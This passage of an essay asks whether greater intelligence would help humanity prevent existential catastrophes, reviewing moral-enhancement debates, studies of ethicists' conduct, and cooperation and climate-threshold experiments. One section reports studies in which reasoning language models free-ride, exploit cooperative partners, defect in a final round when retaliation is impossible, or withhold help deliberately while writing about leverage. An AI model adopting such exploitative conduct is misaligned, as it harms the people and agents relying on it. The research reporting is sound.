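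The revised counts are also uncertain. The lowest, 1 million, is based on an assumed worldwide average score of 90. The highest, 7.5 million, includes 6.1 million people in East Asia, based on an assumed average of 105 there. Using slightly lower averages for China reduces the East Asian total to between 4.5 and 5.5 million. The Chinese averages are doubtful because testers may have drawn too heavily on Beijing and Shanghai.

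The inference has a more serious problem, which is that even an exact count would not show whether judgement goes with intelligence. That requires comparing very able people with everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the 1 million people above 145 work on the risk from AI, along with 4,000 of the other 8 billion. Then 99.9 per cent of the very able are not working on it, but they are still 2,000 times as likely to do so as other people. The link between intelligence and working on the risk can therefore be very strong even if almost none of the very able work on it.

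The commenter also assumes that ignoring the risk is a mistake. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters that AI has a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction may reasonably decide to work on malaria instead, especially if they are better at biology than at computer science.

tsvibt answered the commenter that strategic competence belongs with several other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems or organising large groups of people. He thinks each of these takes high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. People who have the traits achieve more if they are also more intelligent. People who lack them can make up for it with intelligence and the right ideas, but only at "a fairly poor rate". For example, someone with no natural gift for understanding other people can learn to do it by being very clever and working very hard.

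If he is right, most clever people would have ordinary strategic judgement, as the commenter observed, and enhancement would still help the few who had the other traits. He calls this a guess, and it is hard to test because nobody has identified those traits, so they can't yet be measured.

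## Does understanding a danger make people want to prevent it?

Caring about the outcome is one trait that may matter. If people who understand a danger better also care more about preventing it, greater intelligence would provide some of the motive as well as the ability, and the strong claim would look much more plausible. Philosophers have argued about this since 2008, mostly in a dispute over moral enhancement, which is any means of improving people's motives or conduct.

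### Is wrongdoing mostly a mistake?

John Harris thinks moral improvement mostly requires better reasoning. His main example is racial prejudice. He thinks a strong dislike of some group probably comes from false beliefs about it or careless generalising from a few people, and that education can correct both. He doubts that it is a gut reaction, like a fear of spiders. He points out that racism has declined dramatically over the last hundred years without anyone taking drugs to reduce it.

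Harris's argument depends on the premise that people do wrong mainly because they are mistaken, and would mostly behave well if corrected. His own example, the decline in racism, only partly supports this. The causes he lists include public disapproval and legislation, which deter people from acting on a prejudice even if they still believe it. Persson and Savulescu also suspect that some of the decline is only apparent, and that hostility to outsiders returns when resources run short. They give the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as examples.

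Harris himself concedes the weakest point in his argument when he writes of "how lamentably bad we are at doing what we know we should". Persson and Savulescu reply that if knowing what is right isn't enough to make people do it, improving their knowledge isn't enough either. People also need a motive strong enough to overpower selfishness and favouritism. Rakić (2014), in *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias*, makes the same objection. Someone could learn that racial prejudice is wrong without becoming motivated to act on it.

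Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, imagines a judge who grew up among racists and knows that his upbringing still makes him harsher towards black defendants. He has no false belief to correct, but a drug that weakened the underlying emotion might help him. Douglas adds that therapists can treat a fear of spiders by gradually exposing people to increasingly spider-like things, without correcting any mistaken belief. To show that racial bias can also exist without racist beliefs, he cites tests of people's automatic reactions, but psychologists have since disputed how well those tests predict behaviour.

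The judge at least wants to be fair, but many people may have no wish to prevent an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks they owe nothing to people born three centuries from now isn't weak-willed when they vote against the asteroid mission. Harris could say that they have reasoned badly about what they owe, but they needn't have made any mistake about the orbit, the cost or the number of deaths.

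### Strengthening the motives themselves

Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice directly, by biological means if necessary. They argue that both traits have a biological basis, partly because identical twins tend to be alike in them. They claim that women are generally more altruistic than men, and suggest that biomedical methods might make men more like women in this respect. They think the need for stronger motives may explain why people have improved so little morally since Confucius and Socrates compared with technology.

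This argument depends on someone finding an effective treatment, and a trait can be partly inherited without anyone knowing how to change it. Persson and Savulescu admit that finding one may take too long. Harris doubts that any drug could weaken only the bad emotions, since a strong aversion to people who torture others is part of having a conscience. Persson and Savulescu answer that a sense of justice would keep anger in proportion and aimed at people who deserve it.

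More altruism often wouldn't make people safer, because sympathy is usually strongest for people we can see. A very kind official might move money from the telescope survey to a children's hospital. People can also cause harm without being cruel, as Thomas Austin did when he released his rabbits. Rakić and Ćirković (2016) seem to recognise this problem in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, where they say that moral enhancement against existential risk should include a long-term perspective. But taking the long view is partly a thinking skill, which brings their proposal closer to Harris's.

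Harris also objects that people who couldn't do wrong would deserve no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that people given the treatment would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and nobody considers those people unfree. Even if Harris is right about this loss, that is no reason to think moral enhancement would fail to prevent disasters.

### Who would take it?

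The people who most need moral enhancement have the least reason to want it, and even ordinary people seem unenthusiastic. Douglas cites a survey about nineteen traits that biomedical technology might one day improve, in which respondents were least willing to enhance their empathy and kindness.

Rakić wants moral enhancement to be voluntary, because he thinks freedom is too important to give up for survival. *The Art of Misunderstanding Critics* (2016) sympathises with this but objects that a voluntary treatment "will certainly not reach the bad guys". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would end humanity if they could. If 90 per cent of the general population takes the treatment but only 5 per cent of these people do, 950 of them remain dangerous. Persuading the remaining 10 per cent of the general population would not reduce that number.

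Persson and Savulescu originally thought a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory. According to Rakić and Ćirković, they no longer advocate this but have not rejected it. A government that could find and treat every member of a secret cult could also search the cult's laboratories, so compulsory treatment would hardly be needed. The officials in charge would also have to decide which motives count as good before anyone's motives had improved.

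In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu defend an even more drastic thought experiment called the God Machine. This computer would predict people's decisions and block any decision to commit an atrocity, but they argue that it would still leave people a great deal of freedom. Rakić and Ćirković call it a "police machine" and ask who would control it. The machine would prevent harm without making anyone want to prevent it, so it is a proposal for an extremely powerful institution.

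Voluntary enhancement is more promising against indifference than against malice. Douglas describes someone who thinks they ought to care more about the global poor and sets their television to flash pictures of poverty too briefly to notice. A voter might similarly wish to care more about future generations. If enough such people took an effective treatment, a government might fund the dull precautions it now neglects, even if everyone who wanted to cause a catastrophe refused the treatment.

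### Can thinking and caring be separated at all?

Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that cognitive and moral enhancement can't be separated in the way Persson and Savulescu assume. Carter and Gordon say that enhancing someone's thinking should mean helping them think well, which takes more than knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can't make everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but he isn't thinking well, because he lacks wisdom. Most philosophers who write about wisdom think a wicked person can't have it. So if full cognitive enhancement includes wisdom, it must also make people morally better.

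Many philosophers believe that emotions contain judgements, or even consist of them. To feel grateful, for example, you have to judge that someone has done you a favour. If morality depends on such emotions, then improving people morally requires improving some of their thinking.

The first half of the argument depends on defining cognitive enhancement so that it includes wisdom. Suppose a drug made people much better at chemistry but no wiser. Carter and Gordon could call the enhancement incomplete, but those people could still make more dangerous things than before. A definition can't show whether more intelligent people tend to be wiser. The second half shows that gratitude requires a judgement, but someone can recognise a favour without feeling grateful for it.

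Their practical advice seems sound. They suggest replacing the question of whether an enhancement is cognitive or moral with three others: which traits would it change, would people treat each other better, and would it make anyone more likely to build or use something destructive?

### Do ethics professors behave better?

If moral understanding produces good conduct, people who think about right and wrong for a living should behave unusually well. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared American ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects. They surveyed 573 professors, sent emails that seemed to come from students, and counted the replies to those emails.

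| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think that regularly eating mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Think a typical professor has no need to give to charity | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Say they gave at least 3% of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Replied to the student emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |

The ethicists had stricter opinions about meat and charity, but they didn't clearly behave better. They reported giving more than the other philosophers, though no more than professors outside philosophy. When Schwitzgebel and Rust offered to donate $10 to charity for each completed survey, the offer made no difference to the ethicists' response rate but raised the other philosophers' from 59 to 67 per cent. In academic libraries, ethics books were about one and a half times as likely to go missing as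 other philosophy books.

Across 17 measures, weighted equally, ethicists fell short of the relevant standard 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The link between what people thought was right and what they did was weak in every group, with an average correlation of about 0.2. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

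In an earlier draft of their main survey, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust set out several theories that such results could support or undermine. One is that moral reflection leads people to discover moral truths and behave better as a result, and another is that they discover these truths but don't change their behavior. The results fit the second theory better if the ethicists' stricter opinions are correct. Alternatively, people who behave worse than average may be drawn to ethics and improve until their behavior is average, though nobody has shown this.

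In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the main survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and got nearly the same result. Ethicists again had stricter opinions but did not generally behave better, except that they were more likely to be vegetarian.

All these studies compare professors with other professors, who are presumably about equally intelligent. They therefore test whether thinking about morality improves conduct, which Harris's argument depends on, but can't show whether more intelligent people behave better. They also mostly measure small acts, and someone who forgets to return a library book might still refuse to work on a dangerous pathogen.

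An experiment with students gives Harris more support. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to read and discuss an argument about either eating meat or giving to charity, then checked receipts from campus restaurants. Among students who discussed meat, the share of purchases containing it fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while it stayed at 52 per cent among those who discussed charity. So an argument can change what people do, at least for a while. But the discussion presumably left most meat purchases unchanged, and students could buy less meat without risking their careers.

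### Are more intelligent people more patient or kinder?

Preventing a distant disaster means giving something up now for a later benefit. Psychologists measure willingness to make a simple version of this trade by asking people to choose between, say, $50 today and $80 in three months. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray (2008) combined 24 studies and found that more intelligent people tended to show less delay discounting, the preference for the smaller, earlier reward. The correlation between intelligence and patience was 0.23.

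If both traits follow a bell curve, this means that about 57 of every 100 people with above-average intelligence are also more patient than average, compared with 43 of every 100 people with below-average intelligence. Many intelligent people are still impatient. Some of the link may come from wealth, because someone who needs the $50 for rent has a good reason not to wait. People who wait for the $80 also get to spend it themselves, whereas almost all the benefit of preventing extinction in 2300 would go to other people.

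Intelligence has even less to do with kindness. Jeromy Anglim and colleagues (2022) combined studies of personality and intelligence covering more than 160,000 people. They found a correlation weaker than 0.1 between intelligence and agreeableness, the closest to kindness of the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure. At that strength, fewer than 54 of every 100 people with above-average intelligence would be more agreeable than average. The personality scores come mostly from people's descriptions of themselves, which may not match how they behave.

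Researchers have also tested whether thinking harder makes people more generous with money, for example by making some of them decide quickly and others slowly. Hanna Fromell, Daniele Nosenzo and Trudy Owens (2020) combined 22 such experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found an average effect very close to zero. This suggests that more deliberation doesn't generally make people kinder or more selfish, though the experiments didn't measure intelligence itself.

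The most favourable evidence comes from a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries by Armin Falk and colleagues (2018). People who rated themselves better at mathematics tended to be more patient and more altruistic, though some of them may have rated themselves highly on everything. They were also more willing to take risks, which might not be an advantage in someone running a dangerous laboratory.

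### Clever people who wanted a disaster

In March 1995, members of the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult's chief chemist had a master's degree from the University of Tsukuba, the head of its biological work had been a graduate student at Kyoto University, and its science chief had studied astrophysics. One of the men who released the gas, Ikuo Hayashi, was a heart surgeon.

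These men understood what the weapons would do to people, and that was why they made them. Their leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that the world was about to end and that killing someone could be a kindness, because it could send the victim's soul to a better rebirth. A follower who believed this might have thought he was helping the passengers. So Harris could fairly say that false beliefs were to blame. But people who could pass difficult university examinations still accepted those beliefs, probably partly because they were isolated and feared a leader who had defectors killed. They lacked rationality more than intelligence. The case is awkward for Persson and Savulescu too, since making such a follower more altruistic without changing his beliefs might have made him more eager to carry out the attack.

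One cult could be an exception. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog looked for a wider pattern among several hundred members of violent Islamist groups. Of the roughly 200 whose university subject they could identify, about 45 per cent had studied engineering, far above engineering's share of graduates.

People disagree about why engineers were over-represented among extremists. Gambetta and Hertog found little sign that groups recruited them mainly for their technical skills. They give more weight to disappointed ambition, because many Muslim countries trained engineers for prestigious jobs that then failed to appear. That can't easily explain why the same pattern appeared in Western countries, so they add that engineering may attract people who like order and clear answers, and that such people may find a strict ideology appealing. This personality explanation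 is the most disputed. Gambetta and Hertog couldn't give the extremists personality tests, so they relied on surveys of other engineers and graduates. Friends may also have recruited one another, and journalists and courts may record the education of leading members more fully than that of the rest.

Intelligence probably isn't the cause. Engineers aren't obviously cleverer than physicists or doctors, and they were almost absent from violent left-wing groups, where graduates in the humanities and social sciences were common. People of similar ability joined opposing movements, and nearly all engineers joined neither. To use invented numbers, if 500 out of 10 million engineers became violent extremists, 99.995 per cent did not.

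### How much of the wish comes with intelligence?

The correlation between intelligence and patience is the best evidence that greater intelligence would make people want to prevent distant disasters. Even if intelligence caused all of that correlation, a 10-point rise in everybody's test score would make the average person more patient than about 56 per cent of people are now. The share of people as patient as today's most patient tenth would grow from 10 per cent to 13 per cent, while the number of people scoring above 145 would grow sevenfold. The ability to do difficult things, good or bad, would therefore grow much faster than the patience to use it well, and kindness would hardly grow at all.

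Almost everyone wants to live, so people who understand that a needle is contaminated, or that an asteroid will hit in twenty years, already have a motive to act. Intelligence can therefore help a great deal by showing people that a danger threatens them or their children. It helps much less when most of the harm would fall on strangers or people not yet born, because how much someone cares about them seems to vary almost independently of how well they think.

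## Do smarter people and groups cooperate better?

People who care little about one another can still cooperate if they each benefit. Two hostile governments may keep an arms treaty for decades because each expects that if it cheats, the other will start building weapons again. If greater intelligence helps people see when cooperation benefits them, and keep cooperating, it could make coordination easier without changing what anyone wants.

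### Why the next round matters

Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game that works like a small collective-action problem. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or betray without knowing the other's choice. Here are invented payoffs, in points, for one of them:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player betrays | 5 | 1 |

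Each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does. If they play once and care only about their own points, both betray and get 1 point each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes this because players can punish a betrayal later. Suppose each player cooperates until the other betrays, and then betrays for ever. Someone who betrays gains 2 points straight away (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If there is always a chance *p* of another round, the expected number of later rounds is *p* / (1 − *p*). Cooperating pays at least as well as betraying if

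2 × *p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ 2

which is true when *p* is at least one half. The same threshold comes from dividing the immediate gain from betrayal by the gap between the best payoff and the payoff when both betray:

(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2

If the chance of another round is three quarters, a betrayer can expect three more rounds, and so gains 2 points and loses 6.

Meeting this condition makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players expect betrayal, each does best by betraying, and this can last the whole game. Players have to start cooperating and then resist the temptation to betray for 2 extra points, and intelligence might help with both.

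### Clever students in long games

The economist Garett Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admission test. The study compares universities rather than individuals, and students at selective universities may differ in other ways, such as being richer or more inclined to trust their classmates.

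Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos came closer to isolating the effect of intelligence in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave British students a reasoning test, then invited them back two days later to play for money. They put the higher scorers in one session and the lower scorers in another, without telling the students why. Each student played the prisoner's dilemma with a series of anonymous partners. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

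At first, the two groups cooperated about equally often. As they gained experience, the higher scorers came to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the lower scorers about 40 per cent.

Much of the gap arose because lower scorers were more likely to betray their partner after both had cooperated. Doing so earned them 50 units instead of 48 but risked a run of mutual betrayal at 25 each. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. Each lapse was small, but partners retaliated and the damage accumulated. In another game, where breaking an agreement brought no gain even in the short term, the two groups cooperated equally well.

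The higher scorers don't seem to have been nicer, since they were no more likely to say they cooperated because it was right or felt good. When the researchers instead sorted students by agreeableness, the more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percentage points more often at first, but most of that advantage faded. These results are some of the best evidence for the strong claim, because the higher scorers cooperated more under the same rules and with apparently similar motives.

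But the result held only when the rules gave players enough to gain from cooperating. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, so that games lasted two rounds on average, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one unusual session of higher scorers.

The formula doesn't explain this. With these payoffs it requires only an 8 per cent chance of another round, so cooperation could have lasted in the shorter games too. But a player doesn't know what a new partner will do, and loses 13 units by cooperating with one who always betrays. Given the payoffs, cooperating is worth the risk only if at least about 16 per cent of partners in the longer games, or 38 per cent in the shorter ones, are willing to cooperate (and to retaliate if betrayed). In the shorter games, the higher scorers earned about as much by betraying as by cooperating, so betraying there wasn't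 necessarily a mistake that a cleverer person would have avoided.

Proto and colleagues also ran sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers. Both groups cooperated more over time, and the lower scorers did better than when kept apart. Perhaps the higher scorers taught them by rewarding cooperation and reliably punishing betrayal. If so, a population could benefit substantially from some very able members, even if most people became no more able.

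Whether smarter people cooperate better may depend on their not knowing each other's intelligence. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher scorers trusted a less able partner less. Cognitive enhancement might have a similar effect if only some people received it and others could tell who they were.

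### Partners who never meet again

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, nobody can retaliate, so a clever player who cares only about points should betray. Satoshi Kanazawa and Linus Fontaine (2013) found that more intelligent people did betray more often in one such game. A study of trainee truck drivers by Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009), described by Proto and colleagues, suggests the opposite. In its trust game, the first player could send money to a second, who decided how much to send back. Drivers with higher test scores sent more, although a selfish partner would have kept it all. As second players, they returned more than other drivers did to generous partners and less to stingy ones.

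The drivers' behaviour could be a habit learned from ordinary life, where people usually meet again. Either way, the evidence from one-shot games is too mixed to show that intelligence makes people more cooperative in general. It fits better with the idea that more intelligent people are quicker to match what their partners do, which helps only if the partners are cooperating.

### When everyone faces the same disaster

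Cooperation doesn't always need a partner who retaliates. If too little effort brings a disaster on everybody, fear of the disaster may be enough.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played once in groups of ten for real money. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05, but if the group bought too few in total, a "catastrophe" cost each member about €15. Before buying, players announced how much they intended to contribute, but these announcements were not binding.

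Half of the groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips, and 18 of those 20 avoided the catastrophe. In each of the two groups that failed, one person had contributed far less than they had pledged. The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number afterwards. All 20 suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen of them had bought so few chips that it was certain, and the other four had left its probability at 80 per cent or more.

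Knowing exactly how much they would lose made little difference to whether players succeeded. For half of the groups that knew the threshold, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten succeeded.

The threshold mattered so much because knowing it can make contributing worthwhile for an individual player. If a group needs 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135, the tenth can spend €6 on the last 15 chips or lose €15. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has already bought 120 chips. Another expensive chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 return, the buyer gets back €0.20, while the group as a whole gains €2. Everyone would be better off if everyone bought more, but each player loses money by doing so, and the players are back in a prisoner's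 dilemma.

By the same reasoning, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with another 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups in ten were certain to avoid catastrophe and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it, but every group failed when the threshold lay between 140 and 160.

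Knowledge can therefore produce cooperation by reducing uncertainty about the threshold, but it may have to remove nearly all of it. Even if scientists had made the large advance of narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20, the groups would still have failed. Most of the improvement in cooperation came from narrowing the range from 20 to 10.

Real negotiators usually get more than one chance, and better information may reach them halfway through. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six Australian players ten rounds to collect enough money to prevent a loss. Some groups knew they needed $120. The rest knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these groups got a warning that narrowed the range.

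| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that collected at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 70% |

The precise warning seems to have helped, but with ten groups in each row, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could have been chance. The warning had a clearer effect on how much groups contributed afterwards. Still, only two of the ten groups that received it collected the $132 needed to be completely safe.

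None of these experiments measured the players' intelligence, so they don't show that cleverer negotiators would do better. If greater intelligence helps here, it probably does so by making scientists better at locating the threshold. That would work well for an asteroid, since astronomers can calculate how hard a spacecraft must push it. It is much less promising for dangers such as AGI or engineered pathogens, because nobody can say how much safety work would be enough, and the experts in the extinction tournament couldn't agree even on the size of the risk. Barrett and Dannenberg think much of the uncertainty about climate thresholds can't be removed either.

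Being confident about the wrong threshold could also be dangerous. When players knew the threshold, they contributed hardly any more than they had to. The most generous of those 20 groups bought 161 chips, so if the true threshold had been 165, all 20 would have suffered the catastrophe while thinking they were safe.

### Does a clever group need clever members?

Governments and laboratories mostly handle hazards through committees and teams. If a group's ability depends mainly on how well its members work together, making each member smarter might not help much.

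Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 192 small groups a variety of tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, much as people do on the different parts of an intelligence test. A single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for more than 40 per cent of the differences between groups. It was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence test score (a correlation of 0.15). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and if no one dominated the conversation.

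Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) got a very different result from three studies with 312 people. Individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and taking turns in conversation didn't help. They concluded that a group's intelligence depends mostly on how intelligent its members are.

The two figures have different implications for groups of three people chosen at random, if members' intelligence causes the whole of each correlation. If everyone's test score rose by 10 points, Woolley's figure implies that the average group would outperform 57 per cent of today's groups. Bates and Gupta's figure implies that it would outperform 85 per cent.

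Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) later pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, and how a group worked together predicted it better than members' individual skill did. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check, but its sample was far larger than either earlier one. Most likely, members' ability helps and good teamwork usually helps more. Similarly, in the forecasting tournament, intelligence predicted accuracy, but putting people into teams also improved it.

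All of this research concerns people on the same side. Members of a group solving a puzzle gain nothing by letting the others down, so the research is more relevant to estimating a danger together than to getting rivals to share the burden of preventing it.

### Language models that reason more

Researchers can control how much a language model reasons more easily than they can control how hard a person thinks. Some have studied whether reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, cooperate more than simpler ones. They often use a public goods game, a collective-action problem in which players put money into a shared pot that the organisers increase and then divide equally.

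In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tried this with a single model, GPT-4o. It contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it worked through 15 steps first. The comparison is slightly biased against reasoning, because GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the one example they describe, the last step included ensuring self-interest.

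They also compared four pairs of models, each with one reasoning model and a simpler one from the same company:

| Company | Simpler model contributed | Reasoning model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96% | 20% |
| Google | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 99% | 93% |

Over ten rounds, groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned about five times as much as groups of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by taking advantage of them, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less in total.

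In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and could join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. Llama 3.3, a simpler model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always chose the group with sanctions. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and chose that group 28 per cent of the time. People playing a similar game contributed 18.3, and by the end 93 per cent of them had joined the group with sanctions.

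This seems to count against the idea that better reasoning leads agents to build the institutions they need. But reasoning and simpler models also differ in how companies trained them, and the study also found that o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at the highest. But its average earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Punishment also increased, which probably explains the drop, since each token spent on it took three from the target.

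Newer reasoning models cooperate selectively rather than simply free-riding. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cooperated about 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with partners who tried to exploit them. They always cooperated when doing so was also best for the individual player, whereas simpler models sometimes misunderstood the game. The newer models' behaviour is much closer to that of the able students and truck drivers.

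How often a language model cooperates seems to depend more on which company made it than on how well it reasons. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models, which were about equally good at coordination games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models were all within a few points of each other, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and betrayed its partner in the tenth and last, when the partner could no longer retaliate.

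Other abilities don't reliably help either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that in one game, a small OpenAI model cooperated 99 per cent of the time when shown only the previous round, but 25 per cent of the time when shown the last 80. A Google model kept cooperating however many rounds it was shown. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models withheld help even when they lost nothing by giving it. Their written reasoning suggests that they understood the task and held back deliberately, and OpenAI's o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining positions.

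These results are weak evidence about human intelligence, because language models aren't people and have presumably read a great deal of game theory. But they show that an agent can become better at reasoning without becoming more cooperative. Under the proposal to reduce existential risk with AI negotiators, a government would therefore need to check how such a system treats the other side as well as how clever it is.

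### A disaster that happens once

The strongest evidence that intelligence helps cooperation comes from Proto and colleagues' long games, where a betrayed player could retaliate a minute later. After human extinction, nobody could retaliate against whoever caused it. But many disasters would follow years of smaller decisions, such as whether to admit inspectors or report an accident. Rival governments can punish each other over these decisions, so until the disaster they are in something like a long game. The threat of punishment offers no protection against a cult that plans a single attack and doesn't expect to survive it.

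Expecting a disaster can also weaken cooperation beforehand. In the invented game at the start, a 55 per cent chance of another round is just enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If an unrelated catastrophe also has a 10 per cent chance of ending the game in each round, the chance of another round falls to 49.5 per cent, and betrayal pays slightly better. Governments that thought the world was unlikely to last would have less reason to protect their reputation for keeping treaties.

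The threshold experiments are a better model of a disaster that happens once. Barrett and Dannenberg's players had no later rounds, and most of those who knew the threshold still cooperated. Barrett writes that when avoiding a catastrophe is valuable enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement" to avoid it. If scientists could say exactly what would prevent an extinction that threatened people now alive, governments might well do it, even if their motives were no better than they are now.

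In those experiments, though, the people who could prevent the loss were the ones who would suffer it. If the €15 losses had fallen on ten strangers playing the following year, players who cared only about their own money would have bought no chips, however precisely they knew the threshold, because even a cheap chip costs €0.10 and pays its buyer €0.05.

Oliver Hauser and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment in which groups of five could take units from a shared resource, which refilled for the next group only if they took no more than half of it. When each person decided alone, the resource almost never lasted, mainly because a minority took far more than their share. When the group voted and everyone received the median vote, it consistently lasted. Most people were willing to leave something for strangers who could never repay or punish them, but they needed a rule that restrained the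 rest. Greater intelligence would not have given the minority a selfish reason to take less.

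## What happens when those who understand a danger gain by taking the risk?

The people who took too much in that experiment could spoil a shared resource for the next group. A company or government can sometimes put almost everyone at risk, and its own experts may know the odds better than anyone else. If it profits from the risk, it may take it despite knowing the odds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can earn $10 billion by taking a step that might cause $100 trillion of damage around the world. If the disaster happens, the company bears 0.1 per cent of the damage, or $100 billion. For the world as a whole, the step is worth taking only if the chance of disaster is below

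$10 billion / $100 trillion = 0.01 per cent

For the company, it is worth taking until the chance reaches

$10 billion / $100 billion = 10 per cent

| Chance of disaster (invented example) | Average result for the world | Average result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Gains $9 billion | Gains almost $10 billion |
| 0.01% | Breaks even | Gains almost $10 billion |
| 1% | Loses $990 billion | Gains $9 billion |
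| 10% | Loses $9,990 billion | Breaks even |
| 20% | Loses $19,990 billion | Loses $10 billion |

A perfectly informed company that cares only about its own money goes ahead when the risk is between 0.01 and 10 per cent. A cleverer adviser would find no mistake in that decision.

Better estimates help in some cases. If the company thinks the chance is 2 per cent and then learns that it is 20 per cent, it will stop. But if it has held back because it thought the chance was 20 per cent, and research then shows that it is only 2 per cent, it will go ahead, at an average cost to the world of about $2 trillion.

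The company will also spend too little on safety. A $2 billion safeguard that cut the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce the world's expected losses by $1 trillion, but the company's by only $1 billion, so the company would not buy it.

### What could stop the company

A law that made the company pay for all the damage would solve the problem only if the company could pay. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so it would still go ahead at any chance of disaster below 2 per cent. And after human extinction there would be no court to sue in. A government could instead charge for the risk in advance, but the right fee depends on the chance of disaster. It would be $100 billion if the chance were 0.1 per cent and $10 trillion if it were 10 per cent, and the estimates of the two groups in the 2023 study of AI risk were even further apart than that.

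Regulators can act before a disaster by forbidding the step and fining anyone who takes it. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, the company expects to gain $9 billion, so a $20 billion fine would deter it even if it had only a 50 per cent chance of being caught. But the regulator has to know that the step is dangerous, and the company often has the best information and a reason to withhold it.

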